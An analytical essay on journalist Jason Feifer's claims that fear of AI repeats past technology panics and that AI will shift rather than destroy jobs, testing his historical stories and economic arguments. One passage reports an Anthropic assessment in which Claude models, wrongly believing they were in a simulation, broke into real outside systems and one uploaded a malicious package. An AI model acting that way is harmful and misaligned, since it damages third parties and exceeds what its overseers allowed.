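# Jason Feifer on generative AI, jobs and business

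## Who Feifer is and how he explains fear of new technology

Jason Feifer is an American journalist and the editor in chief of *Entrepreneur*, a magazine and website for current and aspiring business owners. Since 2023 he has spoken often about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images, code or video on request. He thinks the anxiety about AI repeats the anxiety about earlier inventions, that AI will shift work rather than end it, and that businesses should adopt it through small experiments.

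Feifer developed most of these ideas before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2018 he published an explanation of why people fear new technology, and in 2021 an account of how they get used to change. His case for staying calm about AI therefore draws heavily on the phonograph, the bicycle and the pandemic, and little on anything specific to AI.

### From old newspapers to advice on change

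Feifer began as a newspaper reporter, took a junior editor's job at *Men's Health* around 2008 and later worked as an editor at *Fast Company*. While there he found Pessimists Archive, a Twitter feed on which Louis Anslow posted old press clippings about the dangers of novels and other new things. Feifer was already writing about the similar puzzle of how every generation can be lazier than the last without civilisation having declined. The two men turned the feed into a podcast, with Feifer producing the show and Anslow running the social media.

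Feifer told the website Human Progress that he had thought he was making a show about history. He then hired a consultancy to survey the podcast's audience, and the top reason people gave for listening was that it helped them feel more resilient about the future. Towards the end of 2020 he and Anslow parted. Anslow kept the podcast's name, and Feifer continued the show as *Build For Tomorrow*. In 2022 he published a book with the same title, which mixes stories of past inventions and present-day entrepreneurs. He has since moved on to another podcast, *Help Wanted*, about problems at work.

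He also writes a weekly newsletter, *One Thing Better*, which offers readers one way at a time to improve a career or a company, and he gives paid talks. Future's author page lists him as a keynote speaker and startup adviser. On *Beyond Unstoppable* (2024), a podcast by the business author Ben Angel, he said companies hire him to explain on stage how they can be more adaptable. Advice on adapting to change has been part of his business since before the focus turned to AI.

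Feifer is not a technologist and doesn't claim to be one. When the payroll company Paychex asked him about data privacy in *Entrepreneur's Jason Feifer* (2026), he answered that "there are people out there who specialize in this, and that's not me". In TriNet's *Change Is Inevitable and So Is AI. Are You Ready?* (2023), a recorded talk for a company that sells human-resources services, he said he doesn't know very many economic terms either. He does have a reporter's access to founders, historians, and the companies that book him.

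Feifer takes a keen interest in who profits from an argument. On Angel's podcast he brought up "Baptists and bootleggers", an economists' metaphor that draws on Prohibition. The Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol out of conviction, and the bootleggers liked the ban because they could sell illegal drink. He saw both types among the people warning about AI, and said that Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, makes a lot of money from people who are afraid of technology. It seems fair to ask the same of a speaker whom companies pay to tell their staff that change can turn out well. The answer doesn't make him wrong. But he has made many of his AI statements among friends: *Entrepreneur* was promoting Angel's own book on AI at the time, and Gene Marks, who interviewed him for Paychex, writes for *Entrepreneur*'s website. (Angel pushed back several times all the same.)

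### Three causes of technology panic

A technology panic is a burst of public alarm about a new technology that later looks exaggerated. Feifer attributed such panics to three causes in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, a 2018 piece for *The Washington Post*. The worry at the time was smartphones and social media.

Feifer argues that new things exist alongside old ones, although people expect an innovation to replace whatever it affects. In the 1920s a dean at Princeton complained that the car was eroding moral standards, because young people could now drive somewhere other than church on a Sunday. Feifer replies that people drive to church and to other places too.

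People also mistake a new form of something old for something new. An older generation sees young people texting when it would have phoned, and concludes that communication is dying. Feifer believes that communication and community are permanent parts of human life and that only their form changes, often so much that the previous generation can't recognise them.

The last cause is protectionism. When umbrellas began to appear in England in the mid-18th century, the drivers of horse-drawn cabs, who did good business in the rain, spread the idea that umbrellas were effeminate.

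Protectionism doesn't fit well with the other two explanations. Expecting wholesale replacement and mistaking form for substance are both errors of judgement, but the cab drivers saw correctly that umbrellas would cost them fares, and they lied about why they objected. So a theory meant to show that fear of technology is mostly confusion also covers people who understand their situation perfectly well.

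Feifer added that the warnings can do damage. Nineteenth-century doctors claimed that novels drove women insane and that bicycles could displace the uterus, and he saw these claims as a way to keep women from reading and getting around. He concluded from the history of such fears that innovation is "always opposed but rarely stopped". He wanted people to drop "meaningless resistance" and discuss specific concerns, such as what limits to set for children or how to make new kinds of transport safer.

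Feifer also hedged, writing that fears about phones and social media may "turn out to be justified" but that the track record of such fears is poor. That record comes from the years he and Anslow spent reading old predictions of doom about dozens of innovations "now taken for granted". That archive is good evidence that people often panic over things that turn out fine, but it can't show how often they panic over things that turn out badly, because it would not include those.

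### The cycle of panic in a society

In June 2021 Feifer returned to the subject in *Tech Fear-Mongering Isn't New—But It's Time to Break the Cycle*, an essay for Future, a magazine from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He credits the idea of the cycle to Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. She calls it the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics, after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill for ever.

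Orben came to it through her research on teenagers and screens. The link she found between digital technology and poor adolescent mental health was tiny: eating potatoes had nearly as strong an association, and wearing glasses a more negative one. She wondered why the public believed something so different, and came up with four steps:

1. A new technology changes the behaviour of people whom society sees as vulnerable, typically children, and the public ties that change to some large worry already in the air.
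2. Politicians take up the worry for their own purposes and look to scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start studying the technology, but they have no ready framework for it and begin more or less from scratch.
4. The research moves too slowly to settle anything, a newer technology arrives, and the boulder rolls back down.

Feifer thinks journalists help keep this going. In the 2018 essay he blamed magazine covers for stoking anxiety, such as *The Atlantic*'s on whether Google was making people stupid. On Angel's podcast he complained that the media will give one dissenter more attention than a whole industry, and that Congress is always looking for such a witness. His example was the campaign against comic books in the 1950s. A psychiatrist told a congressional hearing that comics were harming children, and the frightened publishers adopted a code of self-censorship that, in Feifer's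 view, crushed creative work in the industry for decades. If he is right, opposition sometimes has more effect than "rarely stopped" suggests.

Feifer and Orben also draw different conclusions from the cycle. Feifer uses it to explain why people should discount the next alarm. Orben objects that researchers start over with each new technology, which delays the policies needed to make sure that technologies benefit society. On her account, nobody finds out in time whether a panic was justified. That is a reason to do faster and better research, whether or not the technology proves harmless.

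### Four phases of change in a person or a firm

Feifer's best-known scheme is easy to confuse with Orben's because both have four steps. Orben's describes what a society does with a new technology, while Feifer's describes what a person or company goes through when faced with a change they didn't choose, whether or not it involves technology.

Feifer worked out the four phases during the pandemic, when everyone faced the same disruption at once and he could compare how they coped. *What's Your 'Wouldn't Go Back' Moment?* (2021), his column in the October issue of *Entrepreneur*, names the phases as panic, adaptation, new normal and "wouldn't go back". He defined them more fully for the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. In panic, people see only loss and don't know whether they will ever gain anything again. In adaptation, they start looking at what is newly available and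 push themselves to meet new needs. The new normal brings back comfort and routine. People reach the "wouldn't go back" phase when they have something so valuable that they would not return to the time before it.

Feifer tells the story of Lena's Wigs, a shop in Baltimore whose owner had always served walk-in customers. She thought requiring appointments was a terrible idea because it would put an obstacle in the customer's way, but the pandemic forced her to do it. Sales rose and customers were happier, because she had been running the shop for people who weren't going to buy. Most people who buy wigs do so for religious or medical reasons and don't want strangers browsing around them.

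The management blogger Jacobson (2022) summarises the book's advice for each phase: pause when others panic, change before you have to, lead the way in the new normal, and then seize the new opportunities. According to Leading Blog's review of the book, *Build for Tomorrow* (2022), the question is how fast people can get from the first phase to the last.

Feifer's four phases are a thin description of how change goes. He told Human Progress that he tried them out on podcast hosts, entrepreneurs and advertising clients, who replied that this was exactly what was happening to them. Their replies show that people recognise the story, but not that everyone goes through it. He told the Rotman School that everyone passes through the same four phases, just after saying that some entrepreneurs had been "completely lost" in the shutdowns. The scheme has no phase for them. A shop that closes for good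 never reaches the "wouldn't go back" phase, and its owner is less likely to be interviewed by a magazine.

Feifer's optimism makes more sense as encouragement. He says adaptable people were just as terrified as everyone else but had faith that something good would come at the end. Someone with that faith will probably try more things, which is how the wig seller found a better business. It is decent advice for a frightened owner, but it gives no grounds for predicting that a particular change will leave most people better off.

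### Loss aversion

Feifer attributes the panic phase to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. When a new technology arrives, people first ask what it will replace, then imagine further losses that would follow. The composer John Philip Sousa, for instance, reasoned that the phonograph would lead mothers to stop singing to their babies. Feifer recommends thinking through the gains in the same way, by asking what the technology makes possible and what might follow from that.

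His favourite evidence is a study about pizza. Researchers gave one group a plain pizza and let them pay to add toppings. Another group started with a fully loaded pizza and could remove toppings to lower the bill. Both groups had the same options, but the people who started with everything ended up with more toppings and paid more, in both the United States and Italy. People found it harder to give up a topping they already had than to go without one they hadn't added.

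He also gives a personal example, which fits less well. He bought two bitcoins at $4,000 each and sold when the price reached $16,000. The price kept climbing, and he grew so annoyed that he could no longer listen to news about Bitcoin. But he had quadrupled his money, so his annoyance would usually be called regret over a missed gain.

Nostalgia makes the present look even worse. Feifer once called a series of historians to find a period whose people believed they were living in a golden age. Each told him that people at the time thought the golden age had come earlier, and he kept looking further back until he reached Sumerian clay tablets. Memory researchers told him that part of the reason is fading affect bias, in which the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones. He tells this to companies that are reorganising, where staff miss the days when everyone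 fitted into one conference room.

All of this may well be true, but it leaves the main question open. Loss aversion explains why people give too much weight to a loss, but not how big the loss is or whether the gain will go to the same person. When Chelsea Follett of Human Progress suggested to Feifer that some change really is bad, he agreed, said it depends on the situation, and told a story about overconfidence. The head of a forecasting company had asked him for the earliest and latest years in which Gandhi could have been born, and Feifer said 1940 and 1955. Gandhi was born in 1869, and the lesson was that someone who knows nothing about a subject should give a much wider range. That is a good lesson, and it applies to confident optimism about a new technology as much as to confident pessimism.

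He offered Follett one more test, which is probably the most useful thing in the interview. The test is whether a change's new problems are better than the old ones, rather than whether the change is perfect.

### His main statements on AI

- **2023:** The *Beyond Unstoppable* interview with Angel. It appeared on Dailymotion in January 2024, but Angel mentions that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had "recently resigned" from Google, which happened in May 2023. Feifer rejects the idea that this time is different, opposes an American pause in AI development and supports labels on AI-made material.
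- **14 September 2023:** The TriNet talk. Feifer compares AI to a microwave oven, tells the story of a law firm worried about its billable hours, and cites the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work. He says it is too early to know how transformative AI will be.
- **June 2024:** An interview summarised in Everyday AI's *Entrepreneur magazine editor shares keys to AI innovation*. Feifer urges businesses to use AI to break what is already broken, and accepts that new jobs may not appear as soon as old ones go.
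- **28 July 2026:** The interview with Marks, which Paychex (2026) released on its THRIVE podcast. Feifer calls AI "normal technology", says he is not worried about the loss of jobs, and advises owners to start with whatever in their business people hate.

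## Is fear of AI another technology panic?

Feifer's case for staying calm about AI comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Past alarms about new technology were mostly exaggerated.
2. AI resembles the technologies that caused those alarms.
3. So the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated too, and people would do better to put their energy into using it.

In 2018 Feifer wrote of innovations in general that "the impact is almost never as bad as predicted". In the *Beyond Unstoppable* interview he said that nearly everything people experience "is just a repeat of things that happened before", and that he thinks the same of AI. When Angel said he felt like a guinea pig, Feifer replied that people are always the guinea pigs. He said Samuel Morse's telegraph was also a radical experiment, and nobody could find out what it would do without putting it into the world.

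Angel's better objection was about speed. Britain kept the Industrial Revolution largely to itself for about 70 years by blocking the export of machines and skills, while anyone can open ChatGPT. Feifer agreed that AI is moving faster but said that speed is relative. To people who had only ever heard live music, the phonograph was as radical as ChatGPT, "if not more radical". That may be right about how the change feels, but being used to novelty doesn't help a school or court that needs several years to rewrite its rules. *Does history say AI will kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that new technologies are becoming normal faster. If so, past adaptations are a weaker guide to how people will adapt to AI.

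Feifer also advises people who are already anxious to replace the fear of losing what they have with the fear of not finding the next solution fast enough. This could get a nervous owner to act, but fear of being slow also leads companies to buy software they don't need. Feifer himself said in his 2026 interview with Paychex that there was no need for "a crazy race" to use AI.

### The plague and the pause

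Feifer also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the record of past panics. In March 2020, wondering whether anything good could come of the pandemic, he phoned Andrew Rabin, a medieval scholar at the University of Louisville, and asked whether anything good had come of the bubonic plague. Rabin told him that so many serfs had died that lords had to compete for the survivors, who found they could demand pay. Feifer traces the employment contract to that moment.

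He told the TriNet audience in 2023 that nobody would choose to kill 60% of Europe for this, but it happened. He said people "spend far too much time debating whether or not something should happen" after it has already happened, and that they are doing it again with AI.

The comparison with the plague is strange. Nobody chose the plague, so there was nothing to debate, but companies choose to train each new AI model and governments can decide what to allow. ChatGPT had "already happened" by 2023, but the models of 2026 had not. The plague also helped surviving workers by making labour scarce, whereas people fear AI will make it plentiful. Even then, the gains weren't automatic. England's rulers responded with laws holding wages at their pre-plague level, and lords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom over the following centuries.

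Feifer's objection to a halt is stronger. He told TriNet that if Congress banned AI development, the ban would stop it only in America, and other nations would carry on. On *Beyond Unstoppable* he gave the example of China, which he expects to use AI to build the world's most sophisticated surveillance system. He also asked why anyone should think members of Congress who can barely explain the internet are smarter than Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

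This is a serious problem for any country that stops alone, but less of one for an agreement between countries. Feifer doesn't discuss such an agreement beyond saying that no elected official will find a way to halt AI around the world. The best-known proposal of the time, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked all AI laboratories, not just American ones, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

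In the same conversation, Feifer quoted David Autor, an MIT economist, who had told him that AI is "plastic", meaning that people can mould it, and that "we get the future that we work towards". I think that is hard to reconcile with the plague.

 If people can still mould AI, the most important part hasn't happened yet, and arguing about what should happen is some of the work.

### Sousa and the phonograph

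Feifer often uses recorded music as an example. He told the TriNet audience that Sousa expected people to create less, since nobody would bother to learn an instrument when a machine could play the music. Feifer said that "the exact opposite happened", and on *Beyond Unstoppable* he said that the number of people learning instruments went "wildly up".

Sousa did predict this. His 1906 article, *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, warned that amateurs would give up until only machines and professionals were left. Feifer also enjoys one of Sousa's "wacky" arguments, that a machine never needs a rest, so dancers would never stop to talk and nobody would meet. Sousa's own version was milder. He wrote that the band's breaks gave people a chance to socialise, and that a tireless machine would spoil much of what made a dance wholesome.

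He also had a more reasonable complaint. Companies were selling recordings and piano rolls of his music without paying him, because American copyright law didn't cover them. Congress changed the law in 1909 and gave composers a royalty of two cents a copy. Feifer attributes Sousa's opposition mainly to worry about his income, which is fair, but Sousa was right that he was owed money. Bands under Sousa's name had been making records since the 1890s, so Feifer was wrong to imply in 2018 that Sousa held out against the phonograph before he "eventually allowed his music to be recorded".

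The evidence on amateurs is less clear than "wildly up" suggests. American piano production peaked at around 365,000 in 1909 and had fallen by more than half by 1929, before the worst of the Depression. In the early 1920s more than half of new pianos were player pianos, which could play by themselves and were among the machines Sousa complained about. But school bands spread in the same decades, and guitars sold in huge numbers after the Second World War. Many of those guitarists had records to copy. Sousa was wrong that amateur music would die out, but probably right that families would make less of their own entertainment at the piano.

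Recorded sound also had mixed effects on professionals. Feifer points out that it created jobs Sousa couldn't have imagined, such as DJ and audio technician. But roughly 20,000 American musicians who had played in cinemas lost that work when films acquired recorded sound in the late 1920s, and new jobs for audio technicians were little help to middle-aged violinists.

### Petrillo's strike

Feifer's other music story is about a strike over those losses. He told TriNet that James Petrillo, who led the American Federation of Musicians, took his members on strike over jobs, a concern Feifer called "very reasonable". According to Feifer, nobody performed or recorded, which made room for singers, guitarists and others whom the union had never welcomed, "and thus became the rise of rock and roll". He concludes that industries that withdraw from AI will be left behind.

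The strike, which began in August 1942, was a ban on making records. Union members kept playing in dance halls and on live radio. Most singers weren't in the union, so record companies kept recording stars such as Frank Sinatra, with choirs in place of bands. Feifer is right about singers but wrong about guitarists, since most big bands had one.

Rock and roll didn't become a national craze until the mid-1950s, more than ten years later. By then the big bands had also lost players to the draft, struggled to tour under wartime rationing, and faced a new tax on venues with dancing. Small labels recording rhythm and blues, which rock and roll grew out of, multiplied in the 1940s, and the absence of the large companies probably helped some of them. So the strike may have been one of several causes of rock and roll.

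The strike also went better for the musicians than Feifer's moral suggests. By November 1944 the major record companies had agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to give free concerts. The union could not have stopped recorded music, but its members got a share of the money by refusing to record for a while. Hollywood's writers, who were on strike when TriNet published Feifer's talk, won limits on the studios' use of AI later that month.

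### The warnings nobody collects

Sousa's warning is one of the most famous in the archive of failed warnings, and even it was partly right. The bigger problem with the first premise is selection bias, because the archive leaves out the innovations that people came to regret.

Leaded petrol is a good example of a new technology where the warning was right but doesn't make a funny story. In 1924 several workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making the lead additive. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that the fuel would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed. The industry insisted it was safe. The United States didn't finish removing lead from petrol for ordinary cars until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

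People who collect past technology panics can also count sensible questions as panic. *Before the AI Panic*, a newsletter from Pessimists Archive, the project Feifer used to work on, compares New York schools' blocking of ChatGPT to older protests about calculators, Wikipedia and Google. It quotes John Strack, a physics teacher, who said in 1984 that you can train anybody to punch numbers into a computer, but asked how a student who hasn't learned the concepts will ever program one. Strack was asking a question that a physics teacher ought to ask, not predicting doom.

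Even a doom prediction that looks plainly wrong may be worth rechecking. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, mentions a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. It counters that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years, which is roughly the number of deaths that governments reported. But the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit wasn't far off.

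A feared harm may also fail to appear because people acted on the warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut those gases, and the layer is now recovering. Someone who looked only at the outcome could mistake this for a baseless scare, like the ones about bicycles and novels. But people can also act on a baseless warning. Feifer thinks comic book publishers did this and ruined their own industry for no reason. So when people act on a warning and the feared harm doesn't follow, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the warning was right.

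A more modest version of the argument is still useful. *Does history say AI will kill us* notes, "Few predictions came true, but some did." Because few did, people who raise alarms should have to show some evidence, and the quality of that evidence often separates good warnings from bad ones before anyone knows the outcome. Henderson could point to dead refinery workers and a metal that doctors already knew was poisonous. The doctors who thought novels drove women mad had no comparable evidence. Feifer could fairly ask AI's critics which of these they resemble, but he would then have to examine their evidence.

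In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Grady and Castro (2023) want policymakers to "hit pause" on new rules aimed at generative AI "until the hysteria dissipates". Feifer is more moderate. He told Angel that smart regulation could exist and that nobody should have free rein. Waiting for calm also has a drawback if Amy Orben is right that research on a new technology usually arrives too late.

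### Is AI "normal technology"?

The second premise is that AI is the same kind of technology as the phonograph and the telegraph. Feifer defended it most clearly in July 2026, when he told Paychex that "AI is normal technology" and not "a weird alien force" that will change everything about people's lives. He expects adoption to be slow because people are too busy doing their jobs.

Feifer didn't say where he got the phrase, which comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and people changing how they work, which is the slow part. Factory owners took decades to get much out of electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it, and organisations are rightly slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also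 doubt that rising test scores are much of a guide to how useful a model is in a real job. They think people can keep control of AI, partly with methods that security engineers already use, such as restricting what a system can reach and monitoring what it does.

They use "normal" more broadly than Feifer does. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and both eventually changed nearly everything. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect AI to remake the economy over several decades.

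Many people in the industry expect it sooner. In the *Fortune* article *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI is now driving change faster than humans can keep up. Those leaders sell AI, so Feifer's question about who profits from an argument applies to them too.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has better evidence. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

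This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main point is that even capable models take a long time to change how people work. It is a bigger problem for Feifer's comparison of AI to a microwave oven, whose uses people worked out over decades. A microwave stays the same while its owner experiments, but AI can change so quickly that a business that carefully works out what it is bad at may have to start again a few months later.

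The other difficulty is what the models do when something goes wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

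Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was an ordinary engineering failure, because somebody left a connection open and better isolation would have prevented the break-ins. That seems right but incomplete. The older technologies could be dangerous, and people misused them, but none could pursue a task through a stranger's computer when its user had made a mistake. That difference matters for safety, though we can't tell how much from stories about Sousa.

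### Extinction and loss of control

In his main interviews on AI, with TriNet, Angel and Marks, Feifer discussed work, business and creativity. He had chances to discuss the worst fears, that AI could cause human extinction or escape human control, but didn't take them. Angel mentioned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but called the subject "almost a little bit of a distraction" from nearer changes to society. Feifer replied "Yeah" and went on to say that people don't believe in their own adaptability.

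Feifer came closer in 2023 on Cal Fussman's podcast. According to the episode description, he calmed fears about AI by pointing to the panicked reactions to earlier inventions, while Fussman wondered whether "we are taking baby steps toward the end of humanity". The description doesn't include Feifer's answer.

CSIS uses the same history, listing the population bomb, peak oil and other catastrophes that never arrived, to conclude that people who call AI an existential threat are simply wrong. But it also accepts that one technology does pose an existential risk, so by its own account such warnings aren't always false. Anslow also seems to take one fear of AI seriously, since Rational Optimist Society's *The only AI fear to take seriously* advertises an interview with him about the people who always fear new technology and the one AI fear "worth serious consideration".

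It would be unfair to attribute the CSIS argument to Feifer, but his faith in adaptability has a similar weakness. He told Angel that social structures held during the pandemic, and that people's desire to connect and build is why "we have survived every other thing that has ever been thrown at us". Any surviving species has a record like that, so it is weak evidence that people will survive AI. People adapted to the phonograph because they were alive and could decide what to do with it. Those worried about extinction or loss of control think these conditions may not hold with AI.

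Feifer sometimes sounds much less certain than this. He told the TriNet audience that it was too early to know how transformative AI would be, and that most of today's predictions about it may look wrong in 10 or 20 years because the technology may turn out to be for something else. On *Beyond Unstoppable* he said "I can't tell the future and none of us can". But later in that conversation he said he had "full confidence" that people would create better things as a result of AI, with a net growth in comfort and access for everybody.

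A person can consistently hold both views. Someone who can't forecast a given day's weather can still be sure that July in New York will be warmer than January. But that confidence comes from a complete record of past Julys and a good reason to think the next one will be similar. Feifer's evidence is a selection of past technologies that turned out well.

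## Will AI take jobs and creative work?

Feifer is most confident about jobs. In 2023 he told Angel on *Beyond Unstoppable* that automation "does not create a net loss of jobs", only a shift in them. He said that if it did, everyone would have been out of work since the Industrial Revolution. In July 2026 he told Paychex, "I don't worry about the loss of jobs."

Feifer told Angel that losing a job is a "terrible individual disruption" and that there would be winners and losers, and he told TriNet that people should be concerned. But he expects businesses to use the time AI saves to move people to more valuable work rather than to shrink the workforce. For example, a law firm that writes motions faster can take on clients who couldn't afford it before, and a property manager with less data entry can spend more time with residents.

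### Media jobs, illustration and writers who withdraw

Angel asked Feifer about a case in his own industry. CNET, a technology site, tried publishing AI-written articles, drew criticism and later laid off writers. Feifer said the layoffs "sucked" for those people, but he described a broken system in which most publications pay staff to rewrite whatever is already popular on other sites. He said, "Just because we have something doesn't mean that we should have it forever," and compared CNET to *Best Life*, a magazine that the publisher of *Men's Health* created to attract luxury advertisers and closed when they left during the 2008 recession.

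That's fair to the magazines. But he also said that the people CNET laid off would "go on to do great work elsewhere", and the job numbers in American journalism are discouraging. The Pew Research Center found that newspapers lost about 40,000 newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, while online-only publishers added about 11,000. Many of the other journalists presumably found work outside newsrooms. Rewriting other sites' stories may be dull, but it is also how many young journalists get their first job.

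In 2023 Feifer was using DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to illustrate each issue of his newsletter. He told TriNet that this put nobody out of work, because he couldn't afford to pay an illustrator every week. He's probably right about his own newsletter, but a magazine with an illustration budget could do the same, and then an illustrator would lose a commission.

Feifer was less sympathetic to writers who were trying to keep their books away from AI companies. He thought it was good to discuss how AI fits with intellectual property, but that writers who say they want to "withdraw from this system" were unwise because they would get left behind. But a novelist can refuse to let a company train on her books and still use AI every day, or sell to readers who do. Refusing can also be a way of asking for money, as it was for Petrillo's musicians. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors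 $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of their books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the authors won only part of what they wanted, but they did better than if they had stayed quiet.

In his 2026 interview with Paychex, Feifer described meeting a woman on a plane who had replaced her social media manager with AI. She added that the manager had been pretty bad, and Feifer sensibly wondered whether she had got rid of a role or just an underperforming employee. But an owner who fires a bad manager would normally hire a better one, and she didn't. Feifer also said the job hadn't existed 15 years earlier. It had, though only just, and a job being new is little comfort to the person who has just lost it.

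### What the lump of labour fallacy proves

Feifer's main reason for not worrying is that the worry rests on the lump of labour fallacy, which he calls his favourite economic term. The fallacy is to conclude that any work machines do must permanently leave less for people. Fortune (2026) traces the name to the English economist David Schloss, who used it in 1891.

Feifer is right that the amount of work isn't fixed. When machines make something cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and somebody has to provide those. He told Angel that farm machinery led in this way to a leisure economy and professional baseball. (The first professional team is older than the petrol tractor, but the general point holds.)

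However, refuting one bad argument for job losses doesn't show that they won't happen. The amount of work could grow while machines do most of the new work too. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger makes this point in Continuations' *The Magic Employment Fallacy*. He imagines an economy with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a device that can make anything, including more replicators. That economy could grow enormously without hiring anybody, so growth doesn't have to bring jobs.

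Feifer's comparison with immigration has a similar gap. He says immigrants don't take jobs from a fixed supply, because they are also consumers and so create work. An AI model isn't a consumer. Its owners and customers will spend the money they save, but the number of jobs this supports depends on what they buy.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that published Feifer's 2021 essay, has made the same argument at greater length. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), a16z partner David George calls fears of a permanent underclass the lump of labour fallacy "with updated branding". He points out that the United States lost about 1 million bookkeepers after spreadsheets arrived and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. These totals are good evidence against a fixed amount of work, but they don't show that any of the bookkeepers became analysts.

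George's figures on travel agents are a useful check on Feifer, who told Angel that people had predicted the end of travel agents since the internet began, "but here they still are". According to a16z, travel agencies' payrolls are about half what they were in 2000, while the average pay of the agents who stayed has risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average. George concludes that those who left found work elsewhere, because the age-adjusted share of Americans in work is about the same as in 2000. That doesn't follow, because the share could hold steady even if former travel agents took worse jobs or retired early and other people took the good new ones.

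In *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that the firm has invested billions in AI and stands to gain if people don't fear it. He adds that if the optimists are wrong, millions of displaced workers will need help that nobody has prepared. He quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that if companies succeed in building AI with general human abilities, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

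Other economists think people will keep working even then. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains comparative advantage with two farmers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, while Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up only 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4, so she should specialise in bananas and leave carrots to him. Similarly, people could have useful work even if AI were better at everything, provided there wasn't enough AI to do all the work. But the example doesn't guarantee Adam a decent living. As *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* puts it, a labour market can stay "employed" and still get worse for workers.

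The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts people in this debate into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The patient expect AI to displace and assist workers slowly, over decades, while the excited expect it to create more opportunities for people than it eliminates. Feifer took the phrase "normal technology" from the patient, but he shares the excited group's confidence about jobs. The two views are compatible, but slow change by itself only gives people more time to adjust. David Autor, whom Feifer likes to quote, presents his own hopeful account of AI and the middle class more cautiously than Feifer does. Lichtenberg quotes Autor as saying that "this is not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

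### An example with illustrations

When AI makes workers faster, how much work remains depends largely on how much more people buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% cut in price. If a 1% cut raises sales by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5.

An imaginary studio sells 1,000 illustrations a year and spends 10 hours on each, or 10,000 hours in all. AI halves the hours per illustration, and the studio halves its price. If the elasticity of demand stays constant, sales will be 1,000 × 2^elasticity.

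| Elasticity | Illustrations sold | Hours on each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,414 | 5 | about 7,070 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | about 2,828 | 5 | about 14,140 |

The same software cuts the studio's work by nearly 30% in the first case and raises it by over 40% in the last. For this reason, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy rather than on the technology. Even George accepts in a footnote that demand for some things runs out, since few households want a third car.

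Feifer's law firm story depends on an elasticity above 1, with lower fees bringing in enough new clients to keep the lawyers just as busy. That's plausible for law, where many people go without legal help because they can't afford it, but less so for motions in lawsuits that would have happened anyway.

The example also assumes that each illustration still takes a person five hours, which wasn't true of Feifer's newsletter. When the price of a picture fell to almost nothing, he went from buying none to using one every week. This sharp rise in demand created no work for illustrators, because DALL·E made the pictures.

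### The knitters who lost their jobs

Feifer's favourite evidence that displaced workers go on to better things comes from knitting. He told both TriNet and Angel that people used to knit plain socks all day until the machines of the Industrial Revolution put them out of work. With their time and ingenuity free, they invented the regional styles known today, such as Fair Isle jumpers and Irish cable knits. He says he heard this from a knitting historian.

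The dates in Feifer's story are a problem, because William Lee invented a machine for knitting stockings in 1589, nearly two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Many of the Luddites, whom Feifer mentions in the same story, made their living on these machines in the 1810s. They smashed those of employers who cut their pay or used the machines to make shoddy stockings. They didn't go on to invent a famous jumper, and in 1845 a government inquiry found that machine knitters in the English Midlands were still very poor.

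Women on the Aran Islands developed the Irish style much later, around the start of the 20th century, partly from fishermen's jumpers that had come from Scotland and England. Shops began selling it widely in the 1930s. The women wanted extra income in a poor place and had not recently lost jobs to factories.

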